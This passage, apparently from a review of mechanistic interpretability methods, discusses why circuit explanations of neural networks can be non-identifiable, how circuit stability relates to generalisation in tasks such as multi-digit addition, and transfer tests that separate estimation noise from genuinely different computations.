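On a logical interpretation, u signals that at least one input is on, v signals that both are, and the output means "at least one but not both". On an arithmetic interpretation, u counts the inputs that are on, and the network subtracts 2 when the count reaches 2. To tell them apart, a researcher could run the network on the inputs 0 and 1 and patch in u = 2. The output becomes 2, as the arithmetic interpretation predicts. The logical interpretation predicts no change, because "at least one" was already true. If the researcher records only whether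 the output is above 0.5, the result fits both interpretations.

The evidence fits more than one explanation, a problem called non-identifiability. Sampling variance does not contribute to it, because XOR has only four possible inputs and a researcher can test all of them.

In their later paper on variance, however, Méloux and colleagues note that the causal effect patching measures for a component is identifiable for a fixed prompt and corruption. Once a researcher fixes the configuration and the population of prompts, the expected ranking is therefore unique apart from ties. Non-identifiability arises when the researcher infers a circuit from the scores and an algorithm from the circuit, and using more prompts does not remove it.

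The copying experiments suggest that language models also have many circuits that pass the same tests, but this is not yet evidence that the circuits are independent pathways. Removing any one of the 75 circuits left almost no accuracy, so the edges outside it did not form a complete alternative. The circuits look more like variations on a shared core, although testing this properly would require removing several of them, separately and in combination.

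Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict behaviour or allow someone to control it. On that view, any of the 85 XOR circuits is adequate. The view is harder to apply to language models, because two circuits that agree on the tested prompts may disagree on others. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead ask whether two models share an interpretation, and give conditions based on how similar the models' internal representations are.

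### Instability as a property of the model

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, which links changes in a ranking across subtasks to the model's performance, gives stability a formal definition. For a subtask s, the score of edge e is the expected increase in a loss L when the researcher ablates that edge:

c_s(e) = E[L(model without e) − L(model)].

The scores of all edges together form a soft circuit, which has no cutoff. Two subtasks are α-equivalent if the Spearman correlation between their soft circuits is at least α. For a whole task, let P be a collection of ways to divide it into subtasks. The model is ε-circuit stable if

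min over divisions in P of E[ρ(c_s, c_s′)] > ε,

where s and s′ are subtasks drawn at random in proportion to how often they occur. The minimum means that the rankings must agree on average under every division, including the least favourable one.

The main case study divides addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each addend, from one to eight. In Gemma-2-2B, the subtasks form roughly five families at α = 0.6 but only one at α = 0.4, so their rankings also have much in common. The table shows the model's accuracy on some of the subtasks.

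| Digits in first and second number | Family | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | Equal length | 67% |
| 7 and 7 | Equal length | 48% |
| 6 and 7 | Lengths differ by one | 22% |
| 7 and 6 | Lengths differ by one | 28% |
| 6 and 2 | First number longer | 70% |
| 2 and 6 | Second number longer | 47% |

A model that had learned a general method for addition should do about equally well when the two numbers are swapped. But in three of the 28 possible pairs, swapping them changes accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Total length does not explain the pattern either, since the model is better at adding two seven-digit numbers than a six-digit and a seven-digit number.

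Noise alone is unlikely to sort the subtasks into such orderly families. But the families correspond only loosely to accuracy. The model scores 71% when it adds a one-digit number to an eight-digit one and 69% in the reverse order, although these subtasks belong to different families. The study also extracted only one soft circuit per subtask and did not test whether a circuit from one family works on another. Its edge scores are EAP-IG estimates, so differences in approximation error between subtasks could contribute to the grouping.

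The paper accepts that two soft circuits can implement the same algorithm. It treats this as a strength of the definition, arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms has a longer description and should generalise less well. This argument holds only if the duplicates exist in the model. The copying experiments show that extraction can produce different circuits even when the model may have no separate mechanisms.

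A change in ranking is a warning sign only when the task does not call for a different computation. In a second case study, phi-1.5 evaluated Boolean expressions with and without parentheses. When the only operator was "not", parentheses could not change the answer, yet the rankings changed and performance fell by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the answer, so a good model should process the two forms differently. The rankings changed again, but performance was more stable.

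### Whether a task has one circuit

Wu and colleagues argue that unlimited templates make it infeasible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task. If so, an intervention based on known templates could fail on new ones. They regard the dependence on templates as a shortcoming of current models, because if people can solve all the prompts of a task with one algorithm, a model should be able to do so with one circuit. A model that uses a separate circuit for each template has redundant algorithms and compresses its training data less than it could. They also tested whether training models to have few nonzero weights had merged the circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the same neurons may simply have taken on more functions.

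Inferring redundant algorithms from different circuits assumes that each mechanism produces only one ranking. Noise is unlikely to explain the differences, because the groups of templates are sharply separated, but circuits with low overlap could still be interchangeable. The agreement circuit's failure on a prompt from the other group is more direct evidence of a real difference, though it is only one example.

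Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Every task would then have one circuit by definition, and researchers would have to find out how many such tasks make up what people call subject-verb agreement. Interchangeable circuits would still be a problem, because the boundaries of a task would change with the extraction method unless researchers grouped prompts by whether their circuits transfer rather than by how much they overlap.

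### Experiments that separate the explanations

The three explanations for a disagreement between rankings predict different results.

| Explanation | Effect of more prompts | Overlap within a condition and between conditions | Circuit from one condition tested on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation noise | Overlap rises | About the same | Works about as well as on its own |
| Interchangeable subsets | Overlap may stay low | Similar, or slightly higher within | Works about as well as on its own |
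| Different computations | Overlap between conditions stays low | Clearly higher within | Works much worse |

Repeated extraction gives a baseline for how much rankings overlap. To compare heads on two templates, a researcher can rank them on two separate samples from each template, then check whether the rankings correlate more within templates than between them. If the correlations are equally low, the comparison gives no evidence that the templates differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three extractions per condition, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.

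If the correlation is clearly higher within templates than between them, a transfer test can show whether the difference affects what the components do. The researcher keeps the top k heads from template A, patches all the others, and measures performance on template B, then repeats the test on the same prompts with the top k heads from B. Using the same k prevents one set from scoring higher just because it is larger, and a random set of k heads provides a baseline. The heads from A must also work on A, since otherwise their failure on B shows only that they are a poor circuit.

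The result is harder to interpret if one template's circuit works on the other template but not vice versa. The first template may need an additional step, so its circuit contains everything the second requires. The computations would then differ by that step, but the model would not be using two separate mechanisms.

A control with a known answer shows how large a difference must be for the transfer test to detect it. The two-rule transformers are an easy control, and a harder one could use two rules that share their early components and diverge only in the last layer. A case where the computation should stay the same is also useful. When the researchers removed the ten unrelated words from the copying task in Pythia-160M, the overlap between the old and new circuits was only 0.54, but transfer efficiency was 97%.

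Successful transfer shows that two sets of components can perform the same function on the tested prompts. To test whether they use the same steps, a researcher has to patch in intermediate values for which the candidate algorithms would give different outputs, such as u = 2 in the XOR network.
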